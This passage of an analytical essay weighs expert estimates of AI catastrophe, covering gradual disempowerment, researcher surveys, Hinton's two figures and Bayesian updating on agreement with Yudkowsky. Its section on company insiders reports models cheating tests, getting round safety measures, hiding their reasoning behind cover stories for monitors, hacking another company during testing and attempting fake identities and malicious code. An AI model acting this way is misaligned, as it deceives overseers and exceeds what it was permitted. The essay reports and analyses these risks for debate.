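PC Gamer presented Tegmark's figure as the result of calculations like the one Arthur Compton relied on before the first nuclear test. Compton's colleagues could calculate the risk of igniting the atmosphere because they knew roughly how fast a fusion reaction releases energy and how fast hot gas loses it. Nobody has equations like that for a superintelligence. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), Tegmark and three students found that weaker AI systems often fail to control stronger ones. They tested this only in simplified games that they admit differ from real oversight, so their results are a reason to doubt one method of control but can't establish a 90% chance of losing control.

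Tegmark's estimate is also conditional. In late 2025 he debated a ban on superintelligence with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main author of the US government's AI plan. When the host asked for his P(doom), Tegmark answered for a world that goes on "having nothing like the FDA for AI", according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. (The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States.) He thinks it would be easy to write a law that stops a company from selling a powerful system until it persuades independent experts that it can keep the system under control. His unconditional estimate depends on how likely he thinks such a law is, and could be well below 90%.

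Ball answered the same question with 0.01%, but later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he doesn't take the concept of P(doom) seriously. His number therefore can't meaningfully be averaged with the other man's, which is a conditional forecast.

Tegmark probably learned much of his case from MIRI's circle. When he published *Life 3.0* in 2017, he had been running the Future of Life Institute, which he founded with Jaan Tallinn and others, for three years. The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* on Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a nickname for a rapid jump from human to superhuman AI, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated in 2008. In the passages Hanson quotes, Tegmark writes that people must solve the "goal-alignment problem" before anyone develops a superintelligence, and he discusses how to program a "friendly AI", a term Yudkowsky had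 used since 2001. Hanson objected that technology has mostly improved gradually, and that people have usually been right to wait for concrete problems before working on them. Tegmark accepted this about technology in general but made an exception for AI.

A physicist can check this kind of argument, so Tegmark's agreement is worth more than that of someone who took it on trust. But there is no sign that he found a different argument, or that he had an estimate before he met the people who held this view. The events he now cites can't explain his 90% estimate either. He gave it more than a year before he told Democracy Now!, in 2026, that an OpenAI agent that had hacked into other companies during a test was a "canary in the coal mine".

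### Losing control without a takeover

David Duvenaud's argument is much less like MIRI's. In April 2025 he put his P(doom) at 85%. That August, in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he gave 70–80% by 2100. Much of the interview is about "gradual disempowerment", the subject of a paper he had recently written with five others. They argue that people could lose control of the future even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

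In Duvenaud's scenario, people would first lose their jobs. Economists often reply that there will always be some wage at which a person is worth hiring, because even a superb machine can't do everything at once and is better used on some tasks than others. Duvenaud answers that the trouble of employing someone can outweigh the value of their work. Companies wouldn't hire a 12-year-old, for example, even for a dollar an hour. Once machines are far more reliable than people, putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would seem as irresponsible as letting a child do it.

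Governments would then have less reason to treat their citizens well. Duvenaud thinks Western states have given people education and freedom for the last two or three centuries mainly because educated, free people made those states rich and strong. Citizens without jobs would live on government payments and have plenty of time to campaign for larger ones. A government that silenced them could have an advantage over one that let them block roads in protest every day.

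Culture might also stop serving people. Customs that harmed a group used to die out with it. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. If AIs produce most writing and talk mainly to one another, ideas could spread among them whether or not those ideas benefit people.

This might be pleasant for a long time. Duvenaud imagines families in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. The danger comes when land or energy runs short. An acre that keeps a few people comfortable could instead power computers that simulate millions of minds, and whoever is in charge might come to see those people as "criminally decadent".

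The table compares this argument with MIRI's six premises.

| MIRI's premise | Does gradual disempowerment need it? |
|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Only in part, since competition decides which values survive |
| Instrumental convergence | No, because the companies and states that grow fastest win, whatever any AI wants |
| Difficulty of instilling values | No, since every AI may obey its owner |
| Rapid jump | No, since the change could take decades |
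| Concealment | No |
| One chance | Not in the same form, but people might never win back the power they lose |

A reader could therefore reject most of MIRI's case and still accept Duvenaud's argument. That argument resembles Connor Leahy's account of companies protecting a profitable AI, but it doesn't depend on Leahy's assumption that the AI doesn't care about people.

Duvenaud's argument is weakest in its last step, from losing power to losing everything. He compares people to the English aristocrats who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and missed out on most of the new wealth. But by his own account they ended up only a little poorer, and kings who lost their power often kept their palaces. If the machine economy is thousands of times larger than today's, a tiny share of it would support everyone. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't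 keep such a share forever.

Duvenaud also says the best reason for hope is that people would have loyal AIs to warn them and help them cooperate. He doubts this would be enough, because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as he thinks they did before the First World War. Governments might also not let citizens own an AI that was good at organising protests. These worries are reasonable, but it is hard to see how they justify an estimate of 70% rather than 20%. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in economics and history and hopes that professionals will do better. He is also helping to train a language model only on text from before 1930, to test how well it can forecast headlines from 1940.

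Much of Duvenaud's estimate comes from what he counts as doom. He means a world in 2100 in which almost everything he values is gone, even if people are still alive. If his family and most of humanity died and fascinating machines replaced them, he would still more or less count it as doom. When Wiblin asked what his figure would be if he thought such a future was good, he said 5–10%, for the risk that some permanent ruler gets its values wrong. So two people who agreed with all of Duvenaud's forecasts could estimate the risk of doom at 75% and 7% because they disagreed about whether such a future was good. Hanson, who has written for decades about machines outcompeting people, is more afraid that humanity will lock in its present values and prevent that from happening.

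Duvenaud takes some of his ideas about culture from Hanson, one of Yudkowsky's longest-standing critics, which is evidence that he reached his views by a separate route. But he also has links to MIRI's circle. He told Wiblin he feared "Molochian dynamics", a phrase that goes back to a 2014 essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. Its author, Scott Alexander, is one of LessWrong's most popular writers. Duvenaud also worked at Anthropic on the standard problem of AIs escaping control. He thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a faster takeover, so his 70–80% estimate includes scenarios like MIRI's.

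### Other scientists who fear competition

Andrew Critch, a mathematician, described a similar process several years earlier. In a 2021 essay he imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another faster than people can follow. Each company does what its shareholders want, but together they use up resources that people need to live, and nobody can stop them. Critch thinks aligning each AI with its owner would not be enough, because the danger comes from interactions among many AIs and companies.

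He developed this view after working at MIRI, where he helped write one of its best-known technical papers, on how a machine could assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. His 85% estimate therefore can't be treated as free of MIRI's influence. But he came to stress a different danger than MIRI does, which, like his reply to *AGI Ruin*, suggests that he judged MIRI's case for himself.

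Dan Hendrycks, whose estimate was above 80% in 2023, argued in a paper that year that natural selection would favour selfish AIs, because companies would keep choosing whichever systems helped them beat their rivals. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, estimates 75%. He wrote a long report on AI and extinction with Critch in 2020 and is one of Duvenaud's co-authors on gradual disempowerment.

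These four scientists make the best case that someone can be very pessimistic without assuming a sudden takeover. But they all rely on the same idea, that competition will reward whoever gives the most power to machines, and Krueger has written about it with two of the others, so they don't count as four separate confirmations. If governments turn out to be good at restraining this kind of competition, as they have sometimes been with pollution and child labour, all four are probably too pessimistic.

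### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

In June 2024, Hinton gave two estimates of the danger during a question-and-answer session at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. His independent impression was above 50%, but after allowing for the opinions of others he put it at 10–20%, the figure newspapers usually quote.

The first number is the more useful one for anyone counting opinions, because the second already includes the views of people who disagree with him. Suppose his own impression is 55%, everyone else averages 5%, and he takes a weighted average. To arrive at 15%, he must give his own judgement a weight of only one fifth:

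0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%.

Four fifths of the weight in that answer goes to other people's opinions. The arithmetic is only a guess at what he did, but it shows how little a scientist's own opinion can affect the figure he gives to the press.

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of doom at about 20%. He started from an even chance that AI would match people within a decade, and a better than even chance that it, or people using it, would then turn against humanity. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave less than 0.01% in 2024 and said an asteroid was more likely to wipe us out. The three invented much of modern AI together, so differences in their knowledge of neural networks can't explain the gap between their estimates.

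Hinton's main reason for alarm came from his own research. For decades he tried to make computers learn more like brains, assuming that brains learned better. In early 2023 he decided that digital computers might have the better method. A neural network stores what it has learned in a long list of numbers. A company can run a thousand identical copies, train each on a thousand different books, and then average the changes to their numbers, so that every copy benefits from all million books. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to explain things to one another in sentences, which takes years and loses a great deal. Hinton thought this helped explain how GPT-4 could know far more than any one person, even though it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

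He didn't need MIRI for any of this, and few people are better qualified to judge it. It is a reason to expect AI to become much more knowledgeable than people, and sooner, but it doesn't show that a more knowledgeable machine would want to take over.

Hinton relies on instrumental convergence, an argument he had at least one chance to hear from Bostrom. In 2015 *The New Yorker* described the two men talking at a meeting in London. Hinton already called himself hopeless about AI, though he didn't expect machines to match people before 2070, and he said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. The exception he gave was a baby controlling its mother. Ten years later he suggested that engineers try to give AI something like a mother's instincts, so he evidently sees a way for people to survive.

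An "independent impression" in this sense doesn't depend on other people's conclusions, though it can rest on their arguments. Hinton's is valuable because he contributed a premise of his own and has spent his career in the field. But even the higher of his two estimates is far below 90%.

### What surveys of researchers found

The largest survey of AI researchers is from late 2023, when AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked some of them how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within a hundred years. The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 14.4%, because a minority gave very high figures.

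The answers were rough. AI Impacts asked other participants about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, with no time limit, and the median was 10%. It asked a third group about the outcome from any cause, also with no time limit, and the median was 5%. Extinction from any cause can't be less likely than extinction from one cause, so the wording must have made the danger easier to imagine. These results suggest that most researchers think the outcome is unlikely but don't rule it out, and the difference between 5% and 10% isn't very meaningful.

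The results are also old. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a later and smaller survey, found that only 27% of experts thought existing methods could produce AGI. One of them wrote that language models lack the reasoning needed to "synthesise new knowledge". In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for over 150 years. Researchers who dismissed doom because they thought powerful AI was far away have lost that reason, and nobody knows how many of them would now give a higher estimate.

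Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 replied. About two thirds of those who replied were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Despite his paper's title, he doesn't report anyone's P(doom). The table gives five of the statements.

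| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
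| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that anyone could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to want to preserve itself, and took catastrophe seriously.

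However, the safety researchers and the academics hardly differed on self-preservation, though they differed much more on whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI. Half of all the experts accepted something close to instrumental convergence, although most of them didn't know the term. It seems that AI researchers can find this premise plausible without studying MIRI's work, and that many who find it plausible still don't expect a catastrophe.

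Field's most quoted result, as stated in his abstract, is that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In his detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated. Similarly, only 15% of respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the use of weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones, thought that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

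Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. If he is right, an outsider should give less weight to the typical researcher's estimate of 5% and more to the estimates of the minority who have studied the subject. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read about AI safety and learn its terms. Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers are worried from the start, that 15 of those 20 read about AI safety, that only 20 of the other 80 do, and that nobody changes their mind. Of the 35 readers, 15 are worried, or 43%. Of the other 65, 5 are worried, or 8%. A survey would find a strong link between reading and worry, even though the reading had no effect.

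Field's own experiment gives some support to this second reading. He randomly assigned each participant to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. People became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is a weak test, because the texts took under five minutes to read and few people change their view of a whole field that quickly. Each reading is probably true of some people.

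The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The ten or so safety researchers alone could have produced much of this correlation, because they know the terms from their work and presumably chose that work because they were worried about the risks. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey.

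Field was fairly close to the people whose views he was trying to explain. He lists an email address at Yampolskiy's university, sorted his survey statements using a scheme by Yampolskiy, and took his definition of AGI from MIRI's Rob Bensinger. This would not change people's answers, but it may have influenced which questions he asked and how he interpreted the results.

### People who work with the strongest models

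Almost everyone who has given a near-certain estimate was reasoning about machines that didn't exist yet. Employees of the leading AI companies can now observe models that nobody outside has seen. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who know about the debates inside the two companies. The sources say that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests.

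Two of the problems they describe also appear in MIRI's case. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating, including by getting round safety measures when that raises their score. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning completely, or write a "cover story" to satisfy the checker.

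This evidence is new. When Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that a method of control might work on a weak AI and fail on a strong one, he had no strong AI to examine. Some of it is public. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its own tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and slip malicious code into a public software project. One source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident started a broader change in how the companies think about safety. If so, at least some employees became more worried because of what they saw, not because they read *AGI Ruin*.

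It is less clear how separate the evidence is. Employees of the same company all look at the same models, and the two companies train theirs in similar ways. Many employees are also reacting to the same few incidents, much as people outside reacted to GPT-4. Mills doesn't report how many of the companies' thousands of employees disagree with her sources.

Some of the most prominent insiders also have a history with MIRI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, used to work there and was the main author of the 2019 paper that distinguished outer from inner alignment. Axios reported that in September 2026 he publicly put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A researcher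 quoted by Fortune (2026) said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff probably know more about the strongest models. But many of them also joined the field when almost everyone working on alignment was worried about superintelligence, so their greater concern may partly come from reading Bostrom and Yudkowsky early on.

Even the models' behaviour may not be entirely independent of those writers. Companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including decades of stories and essays about AIs that deceive their makers, and some researchers suspect that models learn to imitate those AIs. This can't be the whole explanation, because giving a model higher scores for cheating encourages it to cheat whatever it has read.

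Commercial interest is a smaller problem here than with founders. Some people dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing because it came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But it is harder to see what employees would gain by telling a journalist that their company's best products may be unfit to sell.

The employees' views still fall well short of near-certain doom. Hubinger puts the risk at over 10% within ten years. If the same risk continued for a century, it would add up to about 65%, but he hasn't said that he expects it to. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment, and wrote that most people "could die" as a result. Mills's sources disagree about whether the problem is fixable, and some want companies to stop training new models. According to Democracy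 Now!, over 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies asked the US government in 2026 to help slow the most advanced work, which a person could want without being near-certain of doom.

The reports also weaken one common reason for optimism, that companies won't release a dangerous model. In his debate with Tegmark, Ball said he didn't think any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. But the employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety rules could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might hold models back even at a cost, but added that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a problem for Ball's argument, because it means a dangerous model could do harm without being released.

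An outsider can use these observations to revise her confidence in the premise they bear on. Suppose she thought there was a 50% chance that very capable models would deceive the people overseeing them, and that doom was 40% likely if they would and 5% likely if they wouldn't. Her overall estimate of doom was then 22.5%. If the reports from inside the companies are three times as probable when the premise is true as when it is false, she should raise her probability of deception to 75%, which raises her estimate of doom to about 31%. Even certainty about deception would raise it only to 40%. To go higher, she would need evidence that deceptive models will pursue goals incompatible with human survival and that nobody will be able to stop them. The employees have not yet seen a model powerful enough to settle either point.

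## How much should the agreement move an outsider?

An outsider who counts only the people who agree with Yudkowsky will probably raise her estimate of the risk too much. She might start with a 10% chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity and give Yudkowsky's endorsement a likelihood ratio of 3. She might then give Roman Yampolskiy, Max Tegmark, Connor Leahy and Steven Byrnes 1.2 each, because she considers them weak judges of his case. That takes her to about 41%. If she also counts six people who know the case and declined to endorse it, she falls back to about 15%.

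Several writers think people should discount this kind of agreement. Their arguments are mostly about why people hold the view, so they could all be right and AI could still kill everyone.

### Yudkowsky's opinion and his record

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel thinks people should read Yudkowsky's arguments, but that the mere fact that Yudkowsky believes them influences people too much, especially newcomers. This influence can be direct or come through "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who have already deferred to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel later pointed to the reaction to "Death with Dignity", which alarmed many readers although it contained no substantial new argument. Cascades are hard to see from outside, so someone who hears ten people predict doom may raise their estimate for each one, even if nine of them got the prediction from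 the tenth.

Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky's past predictions are a reason to defer to him less. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI more capable than humans, probably by 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights to write an AI that would rapidly improve itself. Companies have since made progress by using enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of underrating.

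The nanotechnology prediction is the most relevant because it was also a confident claim that a new technology would soon kill everyone. If Yudkowsky tends to expect doom whether or not it is coming, his endorsement is weaker evidence. For example, if he would be near-certain 60% of the time when doom was coming and 40% of the time when it wasn't, his near-certainty would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

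Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. In the discussion of the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He argued that most people with clean records have them because they never made a bold claim. Ngo also thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident, but he would still defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's. Garfinkel answered that thinking originally and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities. An outsider can accept both points by taking Yudkowsky's ideas seriously without giving his percentage special weight.

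Ngo thought better evidence for Yudkowsky was that effective altruists had moved towards his views over the previous decade. But this is the kind of agreement Garfinkel was questioning. It supports Yudkowsky only to the extent that those people judged his arguments for themselves.

### Who stays to argue

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) worries that people put more work into arguments for AI risk than into arguments against it. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, and he knows of no community that has worked as hard on the opposite case. One of his fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full time than attack it full time, so the defenders have an answer to every common objection, and most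 critics have never heard those answers. A neuroscientist who finds the case for AI doom absurd is unlikely to leave her own field for five years to refute it, so the objection she might have developed never gets written.

Philip Trammell, whose argument Noosphere89 (2025) reposted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, explains how this can mislead sincere people. People stop following a multi-step argument at the first step they find unconvincing, so only those who accept the early steps hear the later ones. If there are six steps and each independently convinces 85% of people, only 38% will accept all six. Yet whichever step a sceptic rejects, believers can truthfully tell her that most people accept it. They will also notice that nearly everyone who knows the whole argument agrees with it. All this could happen even if the argument were wrong.

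Noosphere89 also quotes a suggestion that rudeness can strengthen the effect. If a writer is unpleasant to read, fewer critics will bother to reply, and his followers may conclude that nobody can answer his arguments.

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) defends people who reject arguments they can't rebut. He thinks a clever talker could convince most people of almost anything, so they are sensible to reject conclusions that sound weird. When such people find an argument convincing, that is weak evidence that it's true, because they would often find a false one convincing too. Alexander acknowledges that this rule would also lead believers in astrology to reject the claim that astrology doesn't work, because it sounds weird to them.

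Raemon, who commented on the repost, once held back from worrying about AI for this reason. He changed his mind over four years, partly because he read critics such as Hanson and decided they had missed the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies from critics are some evidence for an argument, but thought the selection effect limits how much anyone can learn from them, because the people who could have written better replies may have left long before.

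Sempere's colleague conceded that biologists also have a ready answer to every creationist objection, and that early supporters of an unpopular but correct theory would look much like people who worry about AI. Almost any new theory starts with a few people who know one another. An outsider would therefore expect a small, connected group around MIRI whether or not the group was right, so its existence is hardly any evidence against doom.

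Agreement between people who have talked to each other isn't suspicious in itself, since good reasons also make people's beliefs more alike. Tracing a belief back to Yudkowsky doesn't refute it either. If the outsider learns that all four of his supporters were only repeating him, she should drop from 41% to the 25% she reached on his endorsement alone, but she has no reason to go lower.

Sempere noticed that people often become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where MIRI is based, and suspects social pressure. He took part in a rationality camp for teenagers, which the Center for Applied Rationality organised until 2019, and thinks that taking people out of their normal lives makes them receptive to strange ideas "whether they are right or wrong". If so, a change of mind at such a camp is almost no evidence that the new belief is right (its likelihood ratio is close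 to 1). The Bay Area case is harder to interpret, since newcomers there meet people who build the most advanced models and may become more worried because they have learned more.

### People who know the case and disagree

The best way to correct for this filter is to find people who worked through the whole argument and still rejected its conclusion. Paul Christiano is probably the most useful example. His reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), came out the same month and lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements.

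Christiano accepts much more of MIRI's case than most critics do. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, that the takeover could be sudden, and that governments could respond badly even if they saw it coming. He also thinks no existing plan for alignment is likely to work without a lot of revision. He disagrees with MIRI mostly about whether people can make those revisions in time.

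Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but says people can still learn a lot from experiments before then. He expects AI to speed up alignment research well before any AI can overpower humanity. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check an AI's alignment research, but Christiano thinks checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field.

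He also thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can choose what to select for. He thinks breeding humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would probably have produced friendly humans, at least up to the abilities people have now. He expects the method might fail at some level far beyond that.

Christiano gives little weight to MIRI's failure to solve alignment because society had put very little work into the problem. He also doubts that MIRI could have solved most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. He thinks Yudkowsky raises many good considerations, but he rejects the near-certainty because he finds Yudkowsky's claims "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument".

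Christiano's own estimate has risen. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the danger from misaligned AI at about 10%. By 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. His better-known 46% also includes other ways things could go wrong, so comparing it with the 10% overstates the rise.

Joseph Carlsmith also went through the case in detail, in the six-step report that *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* summarises. His original total was about 5%. Doubt that the technology will arrive, the first step, explains only part of that low figure, because the probabilities for the other five steps alone multiply to about 8%.

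David Thorstad, a philosopher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case for doom needs a strong version of instrumental convergence and that none of the leading defences establishes it. It is fairly easy to show that power would be useful for many goals, but much harder to show that an AI would pursue power so far that it disempowered humanity.

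There are probably more people like this than the published record suggests. One reader of Christiano's list had already written a private list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin*, and found that eleven of his points were also on Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. The private list is better evidence than a comment praising Christiano's list, because the reader wrote it before seeing Christiano's. It isn't fully independent, since both men work on alignment and had probably read much of the same research.

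### Ten readers

The outsider can now count the people who did not agree as well as those who did. Besides Christiano, Carlsmith and Thorstad, those who did not might include Garfinkel, Sempere and Dario Amodei. Garfinkel put the risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent. Sempere put the chance of doom at about 10%, and the chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be feasible by 2070 at 40%. Assuming all of that doom would come from such systems, his estimate implies about a 25% chance of doom if they are feasible by then.

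The weights for agreeing and declining should describe the same kind of reader. The weak judges, whose ratio is 1.2 when they accept an argument, decline 40% of sound arguments and 50% of unsound ones, so their ratio when they decline is 40/50, or 0.8. With four readers who accept and six who decline, the outsider's new odds are

1/9 × 3 × 1.2⁴ × 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.18,

or a probability of about 15%. The ten readers together roughly halve the odds that Yudkowsky's endorsement had tripled. With readers like these, at least six of the ten would have to accept the case before their opinions counted in its favour.

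These weights are guesses, so the table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Final probability |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| She starts at 1% | 1.6% |
| She starts at 50% | 62% |
| Yudkowsky's ratio is 1.5 | 8% |
| Yudkowsky's ratio is 10 | 38% |
| The four who agree only repeat him (ratio 1 each) | 8% |
| The four who agree reached his view independently (ratio 3 each) | 88% |
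| Five of the six who declined only repeat the sixth | 36% |
| Two of the six who declined count slightly in favour (ratio 1.2 each) | 29% |
| Twenty people decline, all judging separately | 0.8% |

The outsider's final estimate depends heavily on her starting point, which she can't get from anyone else's opinion. Apart from that, the most important assumption is how far Yudkowsky's supporters judged for themselves. Depending on that assumption, her estimate can end up anywhere from 8% to 88%, a wider range than she gets by changing Yudkowsky's own ratio from 1.5 to 10.

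The calculation also treats the people who declined too crudely. Christiano's 46% is far below near-certainty but far above the outsider's 10%, so it gives her a reason to doubt that Yudkowsky's confidence is justified and also a reason to worry more about AI. She could reasonably treat one or two of the six as weak evidence for danger, so the table includes a row with a result of 29%.

The row with twenty people shows the opposite mistake. Many people declining to agree could push her estimate below 1%, but only if each of them judged separately, and she has no more reason to assume that about Yudkowsky's critics than about his supporters.

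She also has to decide whom to count. Garfinkel suggests giving a lot of weight to the average view of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He warns that this group may overestimate the danger, since people who already find the idea plausible are more likely to spend time on it. Leaving out everyone who gave up early would exclude the neuroscientist who found the argument absurd, but including them all would give equal weight to people who never heard most of the argument.

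### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Yampolskiy thinks alignment is impossible, while MIRI thinks people could solve it but won't do so in time. At least one of them is wrong about whether alignment can be solved, but both could be right that nobody will solve it before someone builds a superintelligence.

An outsider can't simply add MIRI's and Yampolskiy's endorsements together, because each supports a different reason for failure. Suppose she sees a 5% chance that alignment is impossible, a 25% chance that it is possible but not solved in time, and a 70% chance that somebody solves it in time. Her total chance of failure is then 30%. If MIRI and Yampolskiy each tripled her overall odds of failure, that chance would rise to 79%.

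Now suppose that MIRI's endorsement triples only the weight of "possible but too slow". The weights become 5, 75 and 70, which puts failure at 80 out of 150, or 53%. Yampolskiy's endorsement then triples the weight of "impossible" from 5 to 15, which raises failure to 90 out of 160, or 56%. His endorsement adds only three points because it supports an explanation she already thought unlikely.

This is a little unfair to Yampolskiy. His arguments about how hard it is to predict and verify AI could persuade someone that alignment will take a very long time, even if they don't prove it impossible. If his endorsement also multiplies the weight of "possible but too slow" by 1.5, the chance of failure rises to about 65%. His disagreement with MIRI is good evidence that he didn't copy this part of his view, but it also means he or MIRI is wrong about the central problem in the field.

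The disagreement also matters for overall P(doom). If MIRI is right, a halt lasting several generations might save humanity, but if Yampolskiy is right, any halt that wasn't permanent would only postpone the danger.

Different reasons are easier to combine when they don't conflict. David Duvenaud and Andrew Critch worry that competition could gradually disempower people even if engineers solved alignment. Someone who gives MIRI's scenario a 20% chance, and gradual disempowerment a 20% chance if MIRI's scenario doesn't happen, should put the total at 36%. But Duvenaud's argument gives her no reason to raise the 20% she gave to MIRI's scenario.

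### Do the low estimates share a source?

Low estimates can also share a source. Carlsmith's report is a possible one, because many people have thought about AI risk by assigning probabilities to his six steps. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that this layout may push Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards low numbers. They estimate how likely each step towards catastrophe is, and Lifland thinks they should also ask how people would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

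A risk estimate can depend heavily on whether someone lists the steps to catastrophe or the requirements for safety. Someone who gives 80% to each of six steps towards catastrophe gets a total risk of 26%. If he instead lists six things that people must get right to be safe, and gives 80% to each, he gets a 26% chance of safety and a 74% chance of catastrophe, though he may feel equally cautious both times.

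Nate Soares has made a similar objection to Carlsmith's method. Sempere felt pressure from people around him to treat that objection as settled, but he would rather give some weight to the possibility that the method is biased and some to the possibility that catastrophe requires several separate things to happen. This seems the most sensible response, and it would put the person in the example between 26% and 74%.

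Like Thorstad, Garfinkel reviewed Carlsmith's report, so three of the six people who declined are connected to it. That doesn't show that the report determined their views. Thorstad's objection concerns the evidence for one premise, and would need an answer even if the report hadn't multiplied six probabilities together.

Professional norms may hold down many more estimates than Carlsmith's report does, because a scientist sounds careful saying 5% and like a crank saying 95%. Garfinkel notes that people who discuss strange and extreme possibilities are often taken more seriously if they express a lot of uncertainty, though he thinks nobody should misreport their level of concern. Christiano has noticed that people drift towards risks that sound less like science fiction, even when those risks are less likely. If most scientists would say 5% whatever they privately thought, an outsider would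 learn very little from a thousand such answers. Geoffrey Hinton's two estimates show how far a scientist's usual public figure can be from his own impression.

Commercial interest could have a similar effect on people who work for AI companies, although Amodei's doubts date from before he had a company. Some evidence may also be missing because publishing it would be dangerous. Anyone who discovered an easy way to build a lethal AI would have good reason to keep it secret, so an outsider might never hear one of the best arguments for a high estimate.

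An outsider can also apply the same discount twice. If someone lowers his independent impression of 50% to 5% because he distrusts MIRI's community, and the outsider then discounts that community herself, she has counted his distrust as well as her own.

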